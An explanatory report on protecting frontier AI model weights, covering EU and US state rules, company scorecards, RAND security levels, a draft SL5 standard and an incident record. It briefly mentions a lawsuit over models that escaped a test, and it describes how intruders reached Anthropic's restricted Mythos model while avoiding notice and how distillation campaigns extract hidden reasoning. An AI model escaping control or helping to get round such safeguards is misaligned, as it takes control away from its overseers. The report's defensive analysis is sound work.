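Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Recitals don't create duties, but this one is a rare mention of protecting datasets in a frontier AI law.

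The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the details for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that a provider may show compliance with the Act in other ways. Signing the code makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but Article 55 applies whether or not a provider signs.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on weights. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. His objection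 was to the code as a whole, so the refusal isn't good evidence that Meta objects to securing weights.

Signers must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their defences should stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal must also take account of what the company's models can do now and are likely to do later.

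The final code doesn't require any of RAND's security levels. It mentions RAND's report on securing weights once, as an example of guidance that a company can compare its defences with. But the code's security goal must cover at least "non-state external threats" and insiders, who seem very similar to the attackers at RAND's SL3. The match is loose because "non-state external threats" could mean a crime syndicate or an amateur acting alone, and each company decides which.

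The EU rules require a company to protect against state attackers only if it expects them. This loophole is limited, because a developer that has told the US government that foreign spies are targeting its weights, as Anthropic did in 2025, would find it awkward to tell EU regulators that it expects no such attackers.

The goal is also stricter than some companies' own policies were. OpenAI and xAI, for example, now have to plan for attacks by insiders. Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from its standard in May 2025, two months before the code appeared. The code doesn't specify how sophisticated an insider the goal must cover, so Anthropic might be able to keep that exclusion, but it would have to explain to a regulator why the remaining risk was acceptable.

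### The code's list of measures

An appendix lists the measures that signers should take. A company may replace most of them with something that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change. For weights and insiders, the list includes:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption in storage and in transit, at 256-bit strength or better
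- confidential computing "as appropriate", to protect the weights while a chip is using them
- hardened interfaces to the weights, for example with limits on the rate of output
- a limit on how many people can reach the weights without going through such an interface
- background checks on staff who can read or alter the weights
- isolation that stops a model from copying itself out
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering

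This list is better than the Frontier Model Forum's because it has at least something on the three subjects the Forum left out: weights in use, limits on outgoing data, and training data. The register is also a cheap and sensible way to avoid forgotten copies.

The code is still much vaguer than RAND's recommendations. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights at SL3, while the code requires a limit but gives no number. It calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate", which largely leaves the decision to the company. Signers need an independent security review only if their own expertise is inadequate, and few security teams will volunteer that they lack expertise. For training data, the code requires protection against sabotage but has no separate measure against theft, though the general network security it requires would help with both.

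A signer must give the regulator, the AI Office, a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale, or shortly afterwards at the latest. The report must set out the Security Goal, every security measure and how the measures meet the goal. The signer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models every six months. It must also report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it.

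The EU has therefore gained comparable accounts of how the leading developers protect their weights, which is much of what the US government gave up when Trump rescinded Biden's order. American companies must now give a European regulator information that no federal law requires them to give their own government. Google signed the code even though it had warned in 2025 that forced disclosure could give adversaries a roadmap. A collection of such reports in one office would also be a very attractive target for theft.

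### Exempt if an open model is better

The code's security rules stop applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The state laws similarly cover only "unreleased" weights.

A second, more unusual exemption lifts the security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief has little reason to steal something worse than what is available for free. But it also makes a developer's duty depend on what other companies publish. When a laboratory releases a very strong open model, every signer with a weaker closed model can stop following the code's security rules for that weaker model on the same day.

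Open models are perhaps six months behind the best closed ones, so the commitment covers only the newest models of a few companies, each for about half a year. Those are the models most worth protecting, so this may be about right. But "inferior" is ambiguous, because a closed model might be worse than an open one at coding and better at biology, and the code doesn't specify which comparison counts. A careful regulator would require the open model to be at least as good at everything dangerous before treating the closed model as inferior.

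The exemption also does not account for companies' commercial reasons to secure their weights. A company whose model has just fallen behind an open rival still has secrets in that model and customers who rely on it, so it will presumably keep guarding the weights, as companies did before any of these laws existed.

### An honest company at SL2

A hypothetical developer illustrates how much the laws require. It has $50 billion in annual revenue, a model above every computing threshold, and security at RAND's SL2, which could probably stop a lone professional hacker but not a criminal gang or a disgruntled researcher inside the company. The developer writes an accurate framework, publishes it and follows it.

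A framework would comply with California's law even if it said that the company relies on ordinary access controls and has no special programme for insiders. It has to discuss insiders because the law mentions "internal" parties. New York's law requires more detail, but a more detailed version of the same framework would satisfy it. In Illinois, an auditor would read the framework, check that the company does what it says, and report that it complies.

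A company that secured its model weights only to RAND's SL2 would probably fall short of EU requirements. If it had signed the EU's code of practice, its Security Goal would have to cover insider threats, which RAND leaves out of SL2. The company would need background checks, training and tighter access, which would move it some way towards SL3. If it hadn't signed, the AI Office would have to decide whether SL2 was "adequate" for a frontier model, which seems unlikely for a model that can help with weapons. The company's best defence would be that the weights of a more capable model were already public.

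The table departs slightly from the facts by assuming that all four laws already apply in full, and that the company has signed the EU code and doesn't qualify for its exemption.

| What the company does | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes SL2 accurately and keeps to it | No breach | No breach | No breach | Probable breach |
| Promises SL3 and stays at SL2 | Breach | Breach | Breach, which the auditor should find | Breach |
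| Loses the weights to a foreign state, with nobody hurt, and reports nothing | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |

The first two rows show an awkward incentive to promise less security. The weights are equally easy to steal in both, but the states can fine only the company that promised more. A cautious lawyer would advise promising SL2. A company that had already promised SL3 could lower its commitment if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and nobody would have to accept the justification.

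The state laws still have some use. They stop a company from advertising security that it doesn't have, and if a company publicly weakens its commitments, journalists, customers and rivals can at least question it. But the laws enforce honesty about security, so a company can comply with them even if its weights are easy to steal.

The penalties differ even more than the duties. California can demand at most $1 million for one violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten and a half minutes. The EU's 3% penalty would cost that company $1.5 billion, 1,500 times as much. For the smallest developer the states cover, with revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

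An attorney general might find several violations in one case. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws, unlike the federal draft, don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. Even so, matching the EU's maximum penalty would take 500 separate violations at New York's higher rate.

### Security as a condition of a defence contract

The one other way Congress has compelled security is through government purchasing. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to draw up a framework of cybersecurity and physical security for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and tampering. The framework binds contractors only once its requirements are in their contracts.

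This route avoids several weaknesses of the state laws. A customer can set the standard itself, ask to inspect, and take its business elsewhere, and losing that business may deter a large contractor more than a $1 million fine. The route also suits the national security case, since the Defense Department has good reason to worry about foreign states. But it reaches only companies that want the department's business, and a thief can target one that doesn't. Where a federal contract strictly conflicts with SB 53, California's law gives way, so a contractor shouldn't face conflicting requirements.

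### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026 only California and the European Commission could have penalised anyone under these four laws.

The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Before then, it could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now also demand documents, get access to models, order a company to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

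The European Commission has not rushed to use its formal powers to enforce the AI Act. Its officials spent the first year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which the Commission's document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls the "first tool of choice". The formal powers are for cases where these dialogues fail. This approach could work well for weight security, because specialists talking privately may fix a weakness sooner than a public case that exposes it. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether the Commission is quietly raising standards or doing very little.

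*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives reasons to worry about the second possibility. It argues that the AI Act relies heavily on industry self-regulation, leaves providers a lot of discretion, and needs technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for. The paper is about AI agents, and it credits the code with demanding extensive cybersecurity measures. But regulators need people who know how criminal gangs work to judge whether a company's defences would stop one, and the companies are hiring the same people.

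In the best-known California case, the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The allegation concerns models that escaped from a test, not the theft of weights by intruders.

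The break-in also fits poorly under SB 53, which has no general rule against inadequate safeguards. The law penalises four failures by a large developer: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false statement, not reporting an incident, and not following its own framework. The break-in may not have been a reportable incident, since loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The most promising claim under SB 53 would be that OpenAI broke its own framework, which must cover the risks of using models inside the company. A prosecutor who wanted to punish weak protection of weights would likewise first have to find a promise that the company had broken.

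## How far company practice matches the promises

There is little public evidence for judging whether companies have broken their promises about weight security. Companies publish a lot about how their models behave but very little about who can copy them. Several groups have scored companies on what they publish, and a few people have estimated how secure the companies are.

### Eight points out of 48

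Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that made the White House commitments, using only what each company had published by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they scored each company on one flagship model, such as OpenAI's o1. Two researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

Three of the 30 yes-or-no indicators concern weights:

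| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity for the weights | Controls that specifically protect weights; general cloud security did not count | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Insider-threat detection | A programme covering the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| Limited access to the weights | Only staff who need the weights can reach them; limits on access to data or code did not count | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

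Anthropic got its first point for describing two-party controls and other practices meant to protect model weights, and its second because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider-risk programme. The policy also mentioned tools for managing access but did not specify that these tools restricted access to weights, so Anthropic did not get the third point. It scored 2 out of 3 (67%), tying with Microsoft and OpenAI for the highest score.

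The 16 companies together earned 8 of a possible 48 points (16.7%) for weight security, and 11 of them earned none. It was the lowest-scoring of the eight commitments. The companies' average across all 30 indicators was 52%.

The paper's tables give a different average for weight security, 22.9%, with ten companies at zero. The difference comes entirely from Palantir's score. In the tables, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models, but in the abstract and main text they counted it as a zero. Excluding Palantir gives 8 points out of 45, or 17.8%, which is probably the fairest figure.

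Several cases besides Palantir are awkward. Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI all scored zero, but anyone could download the weights of the flagship models chosen for them (Llama 3.3, Nemotron-4 340B, Granite 3.0 and Stable Diffusion 3.5). The pledge covered only unreleased weights, so the companies had nothing to guard in those models, though they may have had unreleased ones that they should have been guarding. Salesforce, which sells insider-threat detection to other companies, also scored zero for insider threats because it had not published clear evidence of using such a programme for its own AI.

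The larger problem is that a company may score zero because it prudently stayed silent, and Wang and colleagues accept security as a legitimate reason for doing so. But they also point out that at least one company earned each of the three points, so this much disclosure is possible. The zeros are therefore decent evidence that companies felt little need to account for their promise, but they don't reliably show how well the companies protected anything.

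### Newer scorecards grade the paperwork

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The study was done for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are based on documents published by the end of 2024, and the companies' frameworks have become much more detailed since.

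Protection against theft is one part of a broader category, "risk treatment", where the median score was 21%. Companies do at least agree that frameworks should cover theft protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, which evaluates frontier models, lists weight security among the components that 12 published policies share. Companies lose marks partly because many frameworks use vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard for an outsider to establish that a company has broken a commitment. Seven of the 12 also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might notice if actual security fell short of the written policy.

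A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the improvement would therefore require no new ideas. But Stelling and colleagues compared a very young industry with much older ones, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also scored companies on their written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

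For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. None of the index's 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its model weights. The institute says it can't assess spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

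The grade for safety frameworks is the closest thing to a security grade, though it covers much besides security. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, and xAI a D. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

The evidence behind the grades is more informative about weights than the grades are. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework still recommends RAND's levels, from slightly above SL2 up to SL4, and the reviewers praised this. But the company adopts only RAND's "security goals and principles", not its list of concrete measures. It could therefore aim for SL3 without adopting RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights. This is defensible if DeepMind has an equally good alternative, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

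The index also documents a clear breach of the Seoul commitments, which required signatories to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) both signed, but neither had published one by June 2026. Both companies have less to guard because they publish the weights of many of their models, though the Seoul text made no exception for that. This breach is the easiest to find because anyone can check whether a framework has been published.

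Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause if it could not put safeguards in place, and according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. A pause was the main consequence companies had set for themselves if they built a dangerous model before they could secure its weights.

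### Where the companies seem to be on RAND's scale

Several people have tried to say what level of security the companies have reached, with or without much published evidence.

| Who | What they say | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older talk | Most laboratories at SL2 to SL3 | The speaker's judgement |
| Thiergart, 2025 | Most US companies between SL2 and SL3 | Informal estimate |
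| Anthropic | Protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies | The company's own description |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap*, 2026 | Frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3 | The author's judgement, with some evidence about Anthropic |

The 2026 estimate comes from *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the Mythos announcement. The author doesn't explain how they arrived at SL3, but they cite Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic described allowing only approved programs to run, which is one of RAND's SL4 measures. It also described limits on outgoing data, but it enforces them through the network, while RAND calls for hardware enforcement at SL4. The author thinks OpenAI may be taking similar steps, but OpenAI has published less about them.

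SL3 would be an improvement on the range in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* and on Thiergart's estimate a year earlier. The companies may well have improved, but different people made these judgements without a shared method, so the apparent change could also reflect a difference of opinion.

"SL3" may be generous. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2026 essay on companies' safety claims, quotes Anthropic as saying it is "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights. The attackers Anthropic names are organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams, which roughly match half of SL3. The other half is insiders, and Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from its standard in May 2025. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company with a gap in its SL3 measures has not reached SL3, even if it has several SL4 measures.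 The essay also treats a run of security lapses at Anthropic as a sign of a low baseline.

Rating the whole industry at one security level also hides the least secure company, which is the one a thief would target. The evidence for SL3 is mostly about Anthropic, which publishes more than its competitors. We can infer little from it about xAI, whose framework is meant to defend only against non-state attackers.

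Even one level per company may be too coarse, because RAND's levels describe individual systems and a company has many. Staff use versions of a model with its refusals removed to test its capabilities, and researchers deliberately train models to deceive or misbehave to study them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that such models may be more dangerous to lose than the product on sale, yet a company may never run the evaluations that would trigger stronger security for them. The paper recommends that companies keep an inventory of these models and protect the riskiest to about RAND's SL4. This seems fairly easy to start and sensible, since a company can't guard copies it has lost track of.

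An independent reviewer with proper access could improve on all of these estimates. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with third-party checks on whether the company follows its own procedures and external review of its risk reports. The procedural checks can show whether Anthropic meets its own standard, but finding out which attackers that standard would stop requires a different kind of test.

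### A first draft of SL5

RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what one might look like. The draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, comes from a cross-industry task force that Thiergart co-leads. Contributors included the chief information security officer of OpenAI, the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but they did not necessarily endorse the result. The draft focuses on requirements that companies must start working on years in advance.

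In the proposed design, a company trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, separate "weight enclaves" hold the weights:

- Each enclave sits in a single facility and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed.
- A physical limit on outgoing data prevents anyone from copying the weights out quickly, even if every other protection fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.
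- The buildings follow many of the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals.
- Staff fall into five levels of vetting and monitoring, and critical operations on the most sensitive models need two people's approval.

The standard also covers sabotage, which RAND left out in 2024. It requires outside data to stay in an isolated area until software and people have screened it for attempts to poison the model.

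A model on such a network can't answer customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues expect a company close to automating AI research to get more value from using a model internally than from selling access to it. If they are right, the company could accept SL5 for that model and sell weaker ones under lighter protection. But few companies will want to disconnect their best model if most of its value still comes from customers.

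Several parts of the design don't exist yet or may not work:

- **Chips.** Today's AI chips can't fully protect the weights from the computer around them. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some protections depend on a separate processor, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim to resist physical attack. New hardware security takes years to develop.
- **Vetting.** A private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. The task force doesn't know whether private vetting is enough for SL5.
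- **Poisoned data.** Nobody has a reliable way to detect malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker.
- **Training across several sites.** If encrypted long-distance links aren't safe enough, data centres would have to exchange updates on physical drives, perhaps once a day. That may make some training runs impractical.

One full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model would fit on a single drive, so the volume of data is manageable. The delay is harder to manage, because chips that train a model together normally exchange updates continually.

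The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. That would be faster than the five years of research and development that the speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* thought it could take, but it may still be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei's view that AI may be only one or two years from autonomously building its successor. The model that most needs SL5 could therefore exist before any company can provide it. Companies also wouldn't be committed to using the option, so one could help write the standard and never adopt it.

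### Who would pay for the missing pieces

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is based on a workshop and interviews with leaders from industry, government and civil society about what the field should work on first. More than 20 people took part. They ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft and sabotage of AI as most important, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Confidential computing came fourth, public-private partnerships sixth, methods for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

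The participants also ranked projects by cost-effectiveness, with quite different results. The top six include a library of security resources, specifications for expert attack tests and plans for responding to incidents, but not confidential computing, the hardware module or auditing methods. Information-sharing ranked high on both lists. SL5 requires the hardware, so the field's most cost-effective next steps won't be enough to reach it.

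Gekker and colleagues want public money for protections that a company can't justify commercially. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also calls for support from the US government, but argues that the companies and the people they have made rich should fund much of the research. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so it could afford to spend heavily on security.

Both have a point, but the case for public money depends on what it funds. Voters may reasonably object to paying for security at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They have less reason to object to funding secure chip designs that every developer can use, or vetting that only a government can do. Public money also does little to make up for slower research, which may be what companies mind most.

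Three of the agenda's 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories and could gain from several of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Two of the three also contributed to the SL5 draft. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but they show that few people know the subject well and that many of those who do have AI companies as customers.

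### Checking secret protections

Someone has to check these measures, but an inspector's report could also help a thief. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and described four arrangements that might suit AI. The last column of the table gives their own ratings.

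| Arrangement | Who checks | What happens to a company that fails | Likely security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | Government inspectors and penetration testers | Penalties, or suspension of its operations | High |
| Approval to sell to federal agencies | An outside assessor | Loses its approval | Medium |
| Industry certification | An outside auditor and an industry committee | Loses its certificate, publicly | Medium to low |
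| Voluntary cooperation with government | No compulsory check | Nothing | Low |

American practice on weight security is still closest to the bottom row. Stronger arrangements cost companies more, and Mitch and colleagues think the right choice depends on how dangerous one expects frontier AI to be.

Three of the four arrangements require someone outside the company to see confidential details, but none requires publishing them. In the industry scheme, for example, a public register would show which companies had met a given standard and when, while the auditor would keep the list of weaknesses confidential. The auditor could read that list on the company's premises, as Illinois will allow.

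Some protections are safe to describe openly. The SL5 task force published its network design because a physical limit on outgoing data still works when the attacker knows about it. An inspector could measure that limit without handling the weights. But a company has good reason to keep passwords, unrepaired flaws and the exact placement of alarms secret.

Employees can report problems that inspectors miss, but they need a safe way to do it. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies it assessed, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. The other seven could publish one with little effort and without revealing anything useful to thieves.

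The best evidence of a company's security would come from hiring testers to try to break in. RAND's budgets for its attacker classes give a rough idea of what a realistic test would cost. Imitating a crime syndicate would cost up to $1 million, which any frontier developer can afford. Imitating a standard operation by a leading state-backed group would cost up to $10 million, or 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. A company that passes could still be vulnerable to other attackers, partly because hired testers can't legally blackmail an engineer or use the network access that a state has built up over decades.

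A realistic test of SL5 could cost up to $1 billion, and nobody can buy one. An intelligence agency such as the NSA could come closest to running one, and Mitch and colleagues include government penetration tests in their strictest arrangement. The agency would have to keep its methods and most of its findings secret, so the public would probably learn only whether the company had passed.

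## Thefts, leaks and copying by distillation: the incident record

Successful thefts of frontier model weights would show which protections fail, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts worked on, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

A year later this still seems to be true. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues described weight theft as something that could happen. In October, CFi.CN, reporting on Khanna's letter to the AI companies, called the direct theft of complete weights fairly rare. That wording leaves open the possibility that it has happened, but the article named no case.

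People have leaked weights, though. In early 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta to complain about the leak. About six weeks after their letter, Meta publicly released the weights of the next version. In early 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older Mistral model.

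### Why a theft might stay hidden

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the copying can be quick. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a defence meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, which suggests that a company without such a defence has only minutes or hours to notice.

A company that notices an incident may not have to tell anyone. The three American state laws require a report only after someone is hurt, and reports to the EU's regulator are confidential. Governments may also know more than they publish. Garbarino and Moolenaar received classified briefings for their November report on Chinese models, and the House Homeland Security Committee lists a classified annex in the report's table of contents.

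The lack of reported thefts is fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen a frontier model, but very little evidence that states have not. A criminal gang would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, while an intelligence service would keep quiet and use them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a gang has stolen a frontier model, and a 70% chance that the public would hear about such a theft. If no theft is reported, the estimate should fall to (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%. If the public would hear about a theft by a state only 10% of the time, the same lack of reports lowers the estimate from 20% to about 18%.

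### What hackers and insiders have taken

The known cases involve documents, source code and access to a model.

| Case | What they got | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Hundreds of confidential files on AI chips and data centre software | A jury convicted the engineer who took them |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of the company's technology | The public found out in July 2024 |
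| Anthropic, March 2026 | Details of the unreleased Mythos model; source code for a coding tool | Both became public |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | Outsiders warned that foreign states might have got in too |

In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts. The New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. They may have been right about the hacker, but OpenAI did not disclose the intrusion publicly for more than a year, and another company could do the same with a worse one.

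The Google case is the best-documented theft of AI secrets because it went to trial. According to prosecutors, Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. He pasted text from Google's documents into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. While still at Google, he also worked with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

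Ding took designs and software for the computers that train Google's models, and the charges did not involve any model's weights. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to protect weights very well would barely have slowed him. RAND's strictest example, 400 kilobytes an hour, allows about 3.5 gigabytes a year. That is less than 1% of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, but enough for thousands of documents. Access limits and an insider-threat programme would have been more useful against him.

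The case also shows that strong laws against this kind of theft already exist, and prosecutors did not need a new one to try Ding. Those laws do little against a spy whom American courts can't reach, and the verdict did not require Google to guard its files any better.

Bengio and colleagues mention one more breach at a leading AI company, an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

### The strangers who used Mythos

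Anthropic had several lapses in the spring of 2026. In March a misconfigured system exposed details of Mythos before the company had announced it. Later that month a packaging error exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Neither of these accidents exposed any weights.

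The April incident was more serious. On 7 April, the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies, some unauthorised people also started using it through a third-party contractor's access. TechYes, citing Bloomberg, describes them as members of a Discord channel that looks for information about unreleased models. They used information about Anthropic's other models from a data breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, to guess where Mythos was online. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly avoided using Mythos for hacking so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

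This group could use the model but didn't have a copy of it. Anthropic could cut off the group's access, and the group couldn't remove the safeguards as it could have with stolen weights. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos because it could help hackers, and someone who only wants to find software flaws doesn't need the weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Mozilla used the preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. An attacker with the same access could have looked for flaws to exploit.

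Lindner, one of the people Fortune interviewed, concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. This is speculation, and nobody has published evidence for it. The worry is reasonable, though, because the intruders seem to have used a contractor account and a good guess, and an intelligence service could manage both without much difficulty. The incident also suggests that companies should guard access to a restricted model about as carefully as they guard its weights, but most security pledges and laws cover only the weights.

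### How distillation copies a model

The largest alleged losses come from people who used AI models much as customers do. In distillation, one model (the "student") learns from the outputs of another (the "teacher"). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how competitors do it without permission:

1. **Get access.** Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories go through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.
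2. **Ask about one skill at a time.** The laboratory sends tens of thousands of variations on a prompt, for example asking for an expert data analysis with complete reasoning. Each looks harmless alone.
3. **Train the student.** The laboratory can train its model to imitate the answers. It can also have the teacher invent practice tasks, or grade the student's attempts so that the student learns from the scores.

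The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities in the areas the laboratory asked about, but it doesn't get the teacher's weights and learns little about other subjects. The laboratory still needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it. A thief with the weights gets all of the teacher's abilities immediately, including ones the developer hasn't noticed yet.

Distillation can work with surprisingly little data. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own R1 model, to make several much smaller models far better at reasoning.

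The most valuable outputs are the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of this. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI tested how much the full version is worth by training two copies of the same student model. One copy learned from the teacher's complete reasoning and the other from the summaries and final answers. The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but it is what one would expect, since the complete reasoning shows the student more of how the teacher reached its answers.

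Laboratories have therefore tried to extract the reasoning. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the thinking behind an answer it had already finished. This produces plausible reasoning to train on, though not necessarily the reasoning Claude used.

Anthropic adds that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is probably right, because a laboratory that collects only useful answers has no reason to train the distilled model to refuse requests. The loss of safeguards matters more when the laboratory publishes the model's weights.

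### The campaigns that American companies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents; coding; computer use; vision |
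| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents; tool use |

Anthropic later accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, with 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts in six weeks, according to Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. On average, each account sent about 27 requests a day. A busy programmer might send that many in a morning, so a company can't catch such a campaign by looking for heavy users and has to look for similar requests across thousands of accounts instead.

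Other developers report the same problem. Google described a single campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a February memo to Congress, accused DeepSeek of disguising its methods to "free-ride" on American models. Just Security quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models.

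In September OpenAI announced that it had stopped another campaign, first seen in early July, that targeted its models' hidden reasoning. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

Anthropic's evidence is more specific. The company matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which would be odd for ordinary customers. But Anthropic has the records, so outsiders can't check any of this.

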